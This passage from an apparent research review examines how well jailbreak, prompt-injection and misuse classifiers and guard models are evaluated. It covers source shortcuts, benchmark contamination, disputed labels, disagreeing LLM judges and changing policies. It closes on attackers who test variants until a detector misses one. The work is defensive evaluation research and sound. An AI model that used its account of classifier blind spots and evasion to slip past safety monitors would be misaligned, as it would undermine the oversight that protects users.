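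Holding out one attack method also doesn't ensure that the test attacks are newer than the training data. The eleven methods include some from 2023 and some from 2025. When a 2023 method is held out, the system may have examples of attacks invented two years later. This breaks TESSERACT's ordering constraint, even though the training data contains none of the held-out method's prompts.

### Benchmarks without dates

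Most jailbreak collections could not be used for a time-ordered test. JailbreakDB, which *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) presents as the largest public jailbreak dataset, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and more than a million harmless ones, but no date column. Its five columns hold the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), the user's prompt, the label, the source and the attack tactic.

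Researchers may not use dates even when they exist. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) compares defences against five types of attack. Its human-written jailbreaks are 1,000 prompts drawn at random from JailbreakHub, whose prompts are dated, so it could have compared results by month for that part of the test.

JailbreakDB's source column is a partial remedy, because a researcher could look up each source's publication date and order the sources by year. But some of the 48 sources are compilations, so their dates show only when someone collected a prompt, which may be long after people began using it.

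## Test prompts drawn from the same sources as training prompts

Researchers who cannot sort prompts by date can usually still sort them by source, which matters because a prompt's source can reveal its label. Suppose a researcher trains a misuse classifier on AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests, and on emails from the former energy company Enron, all harmless. If the test prompts come from the same two collections, a classifier that only distinguishes one-line commands from emails will get almost all of them right. But it would wrongly flag a one-line request for a soup recipe and pass an email asking for help with fraud.

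This resembles the malware detector that classifies apps by their age. Taking malicious and benign apps from the same months prevents that shortcut, but prompt collections are harder to match because they can differ in length, format, topic and language at once.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes take this shortcut. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection. Accuracy was above 98% on held-back prompts from the same two collections. They then tested the probes on harmful prompts from two collections the probes had not trained on, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B caught 8% or 29% of the HarmBench prompts, depending on the training collection, and 15% or 42% of the AdvBench prompts. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases also scored above 95% on most of the same-source tests, so a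 high score on such a test is little evidence that a classifier recognises harm.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently relied more on phrasing than on content. But the training data came from only two collections, which made this shortcut unusually easy to learn, and a broader mix might have prevented it.

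### Holding out whole collections

In a source-held-out test, the researcher trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did this with his combined collection of 18 public datasets. Of its prompts, 47% are harmful, including plain requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to divert a model from its task, often hidden in an email or document that the model processes. Two of the datasets used the same password-stealing task, so Fomin merged them for the main test. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contained only harmful prompts and five contained only harmless ones.

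The classifiers were probes on four language models. The table compares their AUC in five-fold cross-validation with their AUC when the whole dataset was held out.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

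(The rounded AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, slightly more than the published figure.)

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Test prompts set aside in advance from the same datasets as the training prompts did not reveal this problem, since the AUC on them was 0.997.

Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy one dataset at a time. These results are for the Llama probe.

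| Dataset | Share harmful | Same source in training | Source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The largest gap is on a dataset in which half the prompts are harmful, so datasets that are entirely harmful or entirely harmless cannot be the only cause of the gaps. Datasets also contain different types of attack, and their creators may define harm differently. Either difference would lower a classifier's score on held-out sources, even if it used no shortcuts.

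This kind of test can be too harsh. When Enron was held out of the training data, the probe flagged 17% of the harmless Enron emails, probably because most of the remaining training emails contained hidden attacks and the probe learned to associate emails with harm. A company that expected to screen emails would presumably include ordinary ones in its training data.

A source-held-out test can also be too lenient, because a dataset similar to the held-out one may remain in training. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain plain harmful requests. Accuracy on the two together was 71% when Fomin held out each in turn, and 45% when he held out both at once. He also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets. These were all harmless prompts, and the duplication makes the test easier.

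Some of the 8.4-point AUC gap may reflect scores on different scales. The source-held-out scores come from differently trained probes, and Fomin pools them before calculating one AUC. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, its harmless prompts can outrank the other's harmful ones, even if both probes rank their own test prompts well. The best threshold did vary widely between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. A difference in scale is still a problem for a company that has to choose one threshold in advance, but it differs from failing to recognise an attack.

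Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and the paper reports that its probes do better than other companies' detectors on some kinds of attack. This commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the gap between the two tests than to doubt that comparison, because the gap counts against the paper's own probes. Fomin has also released the code, and the datasets are public.

### Features that depend on one dataset

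Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to study what the probes had learned. This tool converts a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play. A separate classifier used these features to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

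Knowing that the source is recognisable does not show that a misuse classifier relies on it. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. Let *w*(*j*) be the weight of feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and *w*(*j*, *i*) its weight after training without dataset *i*. The feature's coefficient retention is

*r*(*j*) = the smallest value of *w*(*j*, *i*) ÷ *w*(*j*) across all datasets *i*

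Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 after training on all the datasets. When one dataset is left out at a time, the weight usually stays near 1.9, but it falls to 0.1 without one particular dataset. The feature's retention is 0.1 ÷ 2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all of its weight depends on that dataset.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). For Llama, the share would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

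A useful feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attempts to steal a password, a feature that helps detect them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. The mosscap dataset, which consists of such attempts, contributed more shortcuts than any other dataset that Fomin names.

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier, its average AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance on new datasets, though the drop itself is well supported.

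Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none helped much. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing harmful and harmless prompts, and training the classifier so that its internal representation would not reveal the source. Removing the shortcut features for Gemma worked best, raising source-held-out accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the source worked worst, lowering accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points, so information about the source appears to overlap with information about harm. Fomin tried a limited range of settings for each remedy, and other versions might work better.

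A small change to the probe's input helped more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each prompt with a short instruction asking the language model to classify it, then applied the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. In source-held-out tests on 13 datasets, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as using "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that the method closes the gap. David also works for Zenity.

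The size of the gap also depends on the classifier. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) compared 15 defences. They trained some of the classifiers themselves and tested them on nine datasets not used in training. The best of these, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.97 on familiar datasets and 0.67 on new ones. But its AUC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976, and its detection rate from 96% to 91%.

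Much of the drop in F1 comes from the smaller share of harmful prompts, which lowers precision. Harmful prompts made up 16% of the first test set and 3.5% of the new datasets. The published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. If 16% of the prompts in the new datasets had been harmful, the classifier's error rates on them would have given an F1 of about 0.88. The classifier did get worse, mainly by raising more false alarms, but by much less than the F1 scores suggest. The new datasets contained only 376 harmful prompts, so they may have missed kinds of attack that the classifier would handle badly.

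### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Outside researchers often cannot tell which prompts a developer used to train a guard model. The training data may have included a public test set, a problem called benchmark contamination. Researchers can look for it by writing new prompts and checking whether the model does worse on them than on the public ones.

In a study published in November 2025, Young compared the accuracy of ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell the most, by 57.2 points. However, accuracy exaggerates many of the drops, because only ten of the new prompts were harmless, compared with 500 of the public ones. A program that flagged nothing would classify about 38% of the public prompts correctly and 7% of the new ones, a drop of almost 32 points without any contamination.

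The detection rate avoids this problem. Young does not report it separately for public and new prompts, so the last two columns below give estimates based on the published accuracy figures. The estimates for new prompts are ranges because Young does not say how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model flagged. The published comparison leaves out the tenth model, which caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall.

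| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% |
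| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

The three best models on public prompts still caught far fewer of the new ones. But Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy dropped 26 points with little or no change in its detection rate. Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for generalising well because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it missed about half the harmful prompts in both sets, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

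Young suggests that training on public prompts may explain the large drops, but says the study cannot prove this. The disguises in the new prompts could also be a cause. Across all ten models, the miss rate was 87% for new prompts with a business framing, about 45% for public jailbreaks and 8% to 24% for public, plainly harmful requests. Being public did not make the jailbreaks easy to catch, and differences in how hard the prompts are to detect could alone produce the same ranking.

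Debatable labels could also account for some of the misses. One new prompt is about getting a refund, against the shop's policy, for an item bought eight months earlier, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young reports close agreement among the annotators who labelled the new prompts, but the companies that built the guard models may have used a different definition of harmful.

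Contamination remains possible, especially for the models with the highest public scores. Rewording the public prompts without making them harder would test it more directly. If a guard model caught the originals but missed the reworded versions, memorisation would be a much more likely explanation.

### From a perfect score to zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) found an even larger drop. A detector from the security company Protect AI had an F1 of 1.0 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but an F1 of 0 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public dataset. They treat this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not recognise newer ones.

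The detector wasn't built to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes it as a detector of prompt injections in English and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". JBB-Behaviors contains no prompt injections or jailbreak attacks. *JailbreakBench* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes it as 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks about businesses that have misused donations. The harmful request contains no injected instruction, so a prompt injection detector should let it through.

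Fomin's tests of the same detector support this explanation. The detector caught none of the plain harmful requests, but it caught 74% of the jailbreaks and all of the attempts to extract a password. The jailbreak result also shows that the model card understates what the detector can do. However, it caught only 8% of injections hidden in material such as emails, which are much closer to its intended task. The detector has real weaknesses, but its score of zero on JBB-Behaviors is poor evidence of them and does not show memorisation.

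The zero is also inconsistent with how Neves and colleagues say they calculated it. They say they tried different thresholds and reported the highest F1. At the lowest threshold, a detector flags all 200 prompts, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so no detector with an adjustable threshold should score below 0.67 on this dataset. The published zero probably comes from a fixed threshold, or from a search that did not go low enough.

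GuardNet, the paper's system, scored an F1 of 0.71, only slightly above that floor. At that setting, it caught 85% of the harmful requests and flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Its F1 on the 50 generated prompts was 0.92, but this was the best result from trying different thresholds on those same prompts. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the generated prompts may repeat publicly known attacks. They all list an affiliation with Quickium Technology, which is developing GuardNet, so they had an interest in the comparison's outcome.

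They say that none of the detectors they tested had seen JBB-Behaviors, but this is also doubtful. *JailbreakBench* records a source for each request, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such datasets, notes that some come from AdvBench and HarmBench. A detector could have been trained on those requests even if its developer never used JBB-Behaviors.

### Leakage in language-model security research

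*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) audited all 72 papers centred on language models that it found at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine kinds of error, and every paper had at least one. The table shows the two kinds of error most relevant here. Leakage includes training on test data and training on data that would not be available in practice.

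| Error | Clearly present | Present in part | Likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 15 | 5 | 27 | 47 (65%) |
| Reliance on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 | 17 | 22 (31%) |

The reviewers rated most of these cases as only likely, meaning that they had strong grounds for suspicion but no explicit evidence. For example, a test set might have been online before a language model's developer finished collecting training data. Counting only the clear and partial cases, leakage affected 20 papers, or 28%. A later passage in the audit gives 57% for leakage instead of 65%, without explaining the difference. The papers cover topics from finding software bugs to attacking language models, so these figures are not estimates for misuse classifiers.

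Evertz and colleagues also measured the effect of leakage on models that look for insecure code. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost in proportion to the amount added.

They then looked for leakage in seven existing language models, using a public collection of insecure code. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes, and asked it to complete them. No model reproduced any of the second halves, even approximately. This does not rule out leakage, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. It does show that the public availability of a test set is weak evidence that a model memorised it.

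Only 10 of the 47 audited papers with known or likely leakage discussed it. Across all nine kinds of error, the share discussed was 16%.

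## Disputed and changing labels for harmful prompts and answers

Even a test set that no classifier has trained on can give misleading results if people dispute its labels. Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime starting from 2,674 distinct prompts that the JailbreakHub collection had marked as jailbreaks. Only 938 (35%) met their definition of a jailbreak. Of those 938, 866 were templates with no harmful request attached and 72 contained one.

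The researchers rejected the other 1,736 prompts in three steps. A keyword search removed 1,036, mostly long role-play stories meant to draw explicit content out of a model. Another search found 318 prompts with phrases typical of general-purpose jailbreaks, such as "if you have understood", and the researchers checked these by hand and rejected 95. They then read the remaining 1,320 and rejected 605. The rejected prompts included jailbreaks written for one purpose, harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless or borderline prompts, and notes telling users how to use a prompt.

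Only some of these rejections corrected mistakes, such as notes to users that had been labeled as jailbreaks. Others came from a narrower definition of a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues left out stories that get a model to write forbidden explicit content, which are jailbreaks in the ordinary sense, because they don't work with other harmful requests. The keyword search alone accounts for 60% of the rejections, and it mostly reflects this narrower definition. The 65% rejection rate is therefore not JailbreakHub's error rate. Still, a detector that reproduced JailbreakHub's labels perfectly would have only 35% precision on these prompts under the new definition.

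Labels can also change for reasons other than a difference in definitions. People who apply the same definition disagree about labels, and so do the language models that often replace them. Companies revise their policies, and the online services that researchers use to score text can change without notice.

### Annotators who disagree

Most datasets have three to five annotators per item, too few to show how opinion divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 careless raters, leaving 104 per conversation. They counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements. About 60% of ratings were safe,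 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority view on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone considered 30% of all conversations unsafe, and the majority alone considered 4% unsafe. Under a majority vote, a conversation that 45 of 104 people found unsafe would still count as safe.

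The 34% is probably much higher than it would be for ordinary chatbot traffic, because the conversations were designed to be provocative. Several of the questions also cover things a misuse classifier would usually ignore, such as whether the chatbot took a political side.

With a small panel, the label can depend on who happens to be on it. Suppose 40% of all possible annotators would call an answer harmful. The probability that at least two of three annotators do so is

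3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

If a researcher repeats the exercise with three other people, the two panels will disagree with probability 2 × 0.352 × 0.648, or about 46%. The label can change even though the answer, the policy and public opinion stay the same. WildGuard's test labels come from panels of three. A panel of 100 would almost always label the answer "harmless", but that label would hide the 40% who disagree.

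Most items are less contested than this. ASSEBench is a collection of records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In it, 1,476 records have two human labels each, one under a strict reading of the rules and one under a lenient one. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that about 10% of the records are ambiguous, meaning that their two labels differ. This much disagreement is still enough to change the ranking of two classifiers whose scores are a few points apart.

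### Language-model judges compared with people

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. They may then use its verdicts to decide which attacks count as successful and which answers to include in a benchmark as harmful examples.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If *a* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

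κ = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 to sort the same 200 answers into refusals and compliance. Each classifier labelled 135 answers as refusals and 65 as compliance, and they agreed on 186, so the observed agreement *a* is 0.93. Chance agreement is (135 ÷ 200)² + (65 ÷ 200)², or about 0.56, which gives a kappa of 0.84. This is high, but the task was easy because the requests were plainly harmful and the models answering them mostly either refused or complied.

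Some recent comparisons between judges and people also found good agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) gave the judge and the human annotators the same written policy and scoring guide, and kappa for safe and unsafe verdicts was 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two language-model judges with three people on 80 samples. Kappa between judges and people was 0.71 for the tested models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. The judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another, so some of what looks like judge error may be human disagreement.

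*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported a much worse result. The researchers used five attack methods on four language models, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of the ones it had flagged, finding only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was 57% (53% in another passage of the paper), when guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

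The difference probably comes mainly from which responses were labelled. People labelled only those StrongREJECT had flagged, so the test left out most of the outright refusals, which any judge should recognise. The 57% is therefore accuracy on difficult responses, and a judge's accuracy on everything an attack produces would be higher.

Annotators counted partial compliance with many caveats as harmful, along with instructions that would fail in practice, as long as the response was an attempt to comply. A judge built to detect usable instructions would sometimes disagree with these labels without misreading the response. Together, the studies suggest that judges are reliable on clear refusals and clear compliance but poor on the cases between them.

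Errors on those cases accumulate when an attack produces many responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and an attack generates 100 of them, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, assuming independent errors. Best-of-N, an attack method in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision for that method. This correction is rough, but it shows how a collection of "successful" attacks could contain many harmless answers labelled harmful.

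### Judges and guard models compared with one another

Two judges can give quite different results for the same attack. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, used both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, to judge whether attacks succeeded. The two judges' success rates differed by about 30% for two of the language models under attack.

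Even a single judge may change its verdict between runs. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), rerunning the main judge on an identical prompt gave a different verdict for 4.7% of pairs. Taking the majority verdict of several runs would remove much of this variation, which resembles the day-to-day label flips of some antivirus engines.

The same study compared its main judge with another one on samples of 120 responses, three for each of two language models under attack.

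| Responses | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Main language model | 78% to 87% | 0.33 to 0.59 |
| Second language model | 90% to 93% | 0.43 to 0.52 |

Agreement on the second model was high because nearly all its responses were refusals, which both judges recognised. Kappa is much lower because the judges agreed less well on the few other responses, which matter most for measuring how often an attack succeeds. Agreement was lowest, at 66%, on responses to prompts optimised against a different defence.

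Similar totals can also hide disagreement. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the same 3,150 responses in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 417 unsafe and Claude labelled 478. The paper calls the difference minor. It is about 2% of all responses, but Claude labelled 15% more responses unsafe than GPT-4o did. Because the paper compares totals, it also misses any disagreements that cancelled each other out.

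Some disagreements between judges do not affect a benchmark. The three judges in *ADVERSA* (2026) agreed on all four successful jailbreaks. They mostly disagreed about whether a refusal was absolute or acknowledged the topic first, and both kinds of refusal would count as safe if the only labels were safe and unsafe.

A vote among several judges works best when the judges make different mistakes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between the verdicts of different judges, so it reports its results under several of them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, the judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request and still consistently contradicted the human labels. On responses that three of the four judges had all misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Similarly, dozens of antivirus engines made the same mistake of treating obfuscated harmless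 programs as malware.

Guard models' reliability also varies by topic. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested them on items based on the written policies of several industries and platforms. On Instagram's rules, their average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech but 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. A researcher who used such models to label prompts could get good labels for one category and nearly useless ones for another, and an overall agreement figure would not reveal this.

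### Policies that change after the labelling

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a small example of labels that became outdated when OpenAI changed its policies. OpenAI used its internal policies to test the two models on a moderation dataset it released in 2022, and had to adapt one policy to account for later changes. Otherwise, a classifier that followed the current policy perfectly could have lost points for disagreeing with the 2022 labels. OpenAI does not say which policy it adapted or how many labels were affected.

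The number of labels that a policy change reverses depends on how many items lie near the boundary. In the collection of social media posts described earlier, one policy change altered a fifth of the labels. Weng and colleagues gave four language-model judges a strict policy and then a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, the lenient version might prohibit "clear and significant violations" where the strict one prohibited "any violation". Depending on the judge, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost always from unsafe to safe. These figures are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous records, but they show that a few words about severity can change many verdicts.

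It is often hard to find out which rules applied to an old prompt. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine companies that offer online access to their language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None tied its content policy to a particular model version. The policies covered the whole service, so a researcher would have to match prompts to archived policies by date.

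### Scoring services that change without notice

Perspective is a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google company, that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Its developers define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxicity is different from misuse, since someone can ask politely for help poisoning a person. But Perspective is unusually well documented, and its history shows how labels from a hosted service can change.

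*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 prompts whose published scores date from 2020 or earlier. Originally, 21,744 prompts scored above 0.5, the threshold for counting as toxic. In February 2023, 11,676 did, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it.

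The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models as they were added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

Researchers also often scored a model's new output with the current service but kept the older, published scores for the prompts. The prompt scores determine whether a result counts under "toxic prompts" or "non-toxic prompts". In the models that Pozzobon and colleagues checked, toxicity was generally higher when they updated both sets of scores, because many of the prompts in the old "toxic" group no longer qualified. They found no announcement that explained the changes. Jigsaw had a mailing list for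 updates but warned that the list could not cover every change.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models. Some widely used resources took training labels from Perspective and later used Perspective to score the models trained on those labels. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would score well, just as a malware detector can by learning the mistakes of the engines that label its test set.

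Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will stop after December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement or score new text for comparison with old results. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a snapshot of its scoring.

They point out that OpenAI's moderation service has a similar weakness, because its "latest" label can refer to different models over time. JailbreaksOverTime depends partly on this service. To find jailbreaks among WildChat's real conversations, Piet and colleagues had a language model answer each prompt. They then read only the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers the service had flagged, and treated the rest as harmless. A different version of the service might have selected other prompts.

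Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies change such services. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek's documents show that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months, so a paper that names only "deepseek-chat" as its judge has not identified the model. Five of the nine companies document a way to request a fixed version, but a company can still change the filters or hidden instructions around that version, and outsiders can't check. Abraham and Bucknall measured missing documentation, which shows that unannounced changes would be hard to notice but not that they are frequent.

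### Classifiers that take the policy as an input

A policy-conditioned classifier classifies text according to a written policy supplied with it. Llama Guard's list of categories was an early form of such a policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through a full policy before classifying the text. If a company changes its rules, it can edit the policy without retraining the classifier. A researcher can also use the classifier to relabel an old collection under new rules.

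This works only if the classifier follows the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking exchanges that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". The table shows how often each classifier changed its verdict to "safe".

| Classifier | Changed to safe |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning before the verdict | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

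DynaGuard, the specialised guard model, did worst. It may have learned a general idea of harm in training and applied it regardless of the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing guard models for images often relied on a generic notion of "unsafe" in the same way. It tested each image under two policies, such as a family-safe policy that forbids the image and a more permissive one that allows it.

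The opposite failure is to change a verdict when only the policy's wording has changed. Weng and colleagues tested for this by rewriting policies, for instance by moving an exception to the start, and three annotators confirmed that each kind of rewrite kept the meaning the same. The researchers also reran the judges on identical prompts to measure random variation. Rewriting changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning did. The paper describes the judges as responding about equally to rewording and to real changes in strictness, but in its own figures the response to strictness is much larger, at 32% or more.

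The four judges in this test were small, inexpensive models. A stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording, so this weakness may disappear as companies adopt better judges.

Accuracy still varies widely between tests. The four-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model for custom policies, was right on 89% of items in one test and 72% in another. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored only 46% in OpenAI's internal test, but this test gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if its verdict was right for every policy. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than one that works directly from the policy.

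Hartmann and colleagues object that giving a classifier a written policy only moves the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy, and that people record policy versions no more carefully than model versions. This is largely right, but a written policy is useful because two researchers who get different results can compare their policies, whereas the definition in a conventional classifier is spread over millions of training labels. A written policy does not settle its own borderline cases, and someone still has to update the benchmark's gold labels to follow the same policy as the classifier under test.

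### How far the comparison with antivirus labels holds

Labels on prompts share several weaknesses with labels on files. A Perspective score from 2020 is a snapshot, like a single VirusTotal scan. Judges can also repeat one another's mistakes, as antivirus engines do. The circularity may be worse for text. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), language-model safety has no agreed formal definition, and in practice "safe" means whatever the classifier in use does not flag.

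Someone who doubts an antivirus verdict can run the file in an isolated environment and see whether it encrypts documents or steals passwords. The check is imperfect, since some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is being watched, and people disagree about whether aggressive advertising software counts as malware. Still, an analyst can find out what the file does.

Only part of a misuse label can be checked this way. A researcher can try a jailbreak template on a language model to see whether it works, and can run any code in the answer. Neither test shows whether the model should have helped. A criminal and a company that wants to train its staff may ask for a convincing phishing email in identical words. One provider may allow such requests and another may forbid them without either making a factual mistake.

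Waiting for later verdicts helps less with prompts than with files. Later antivirus verdicts are usually better because analysts have had time to learn what a file does. A later verdict on a prompt may come from a better judge, but it may also be based on a changed policy or definition. Two misuse classifiers can also disagree about a prompt and both be right under their own policies, whereas if two antivirus engines disagree about what a file does, at least one is wrong.

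Labels on plainly harmful requests may well be more stable than those on new malware, because nearly every provider forbids open requests for bomb-making instructions, for example. Unstable labels are mostly on disguised requests, partial answers and subjects with legitimate uses.

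## Attackers who respond to the classifier

A test can overstate how well a classifier will do after release even if its dates are accurate, its prompts come from unfamiliar sources and its labels are undisputed. Its data only show how attackers responded to earlier defences. The jailbreaks in JailbreaksOverTime, for example, were written to get past the chatbots of 2023, before Piet and colleagues' detector existed. Once a company starts blocking people with a new classifier, some of them will look for ways around it.

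### Attackers who test before they release

Malware authors can look for a way around a detector before they release anything, by scanning their own files. Suppose a new detector catches 95% of malicious files in a time-ordered test. An author makes 20 versions of a program, scans them all and releases one that the detector does not flag. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

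1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

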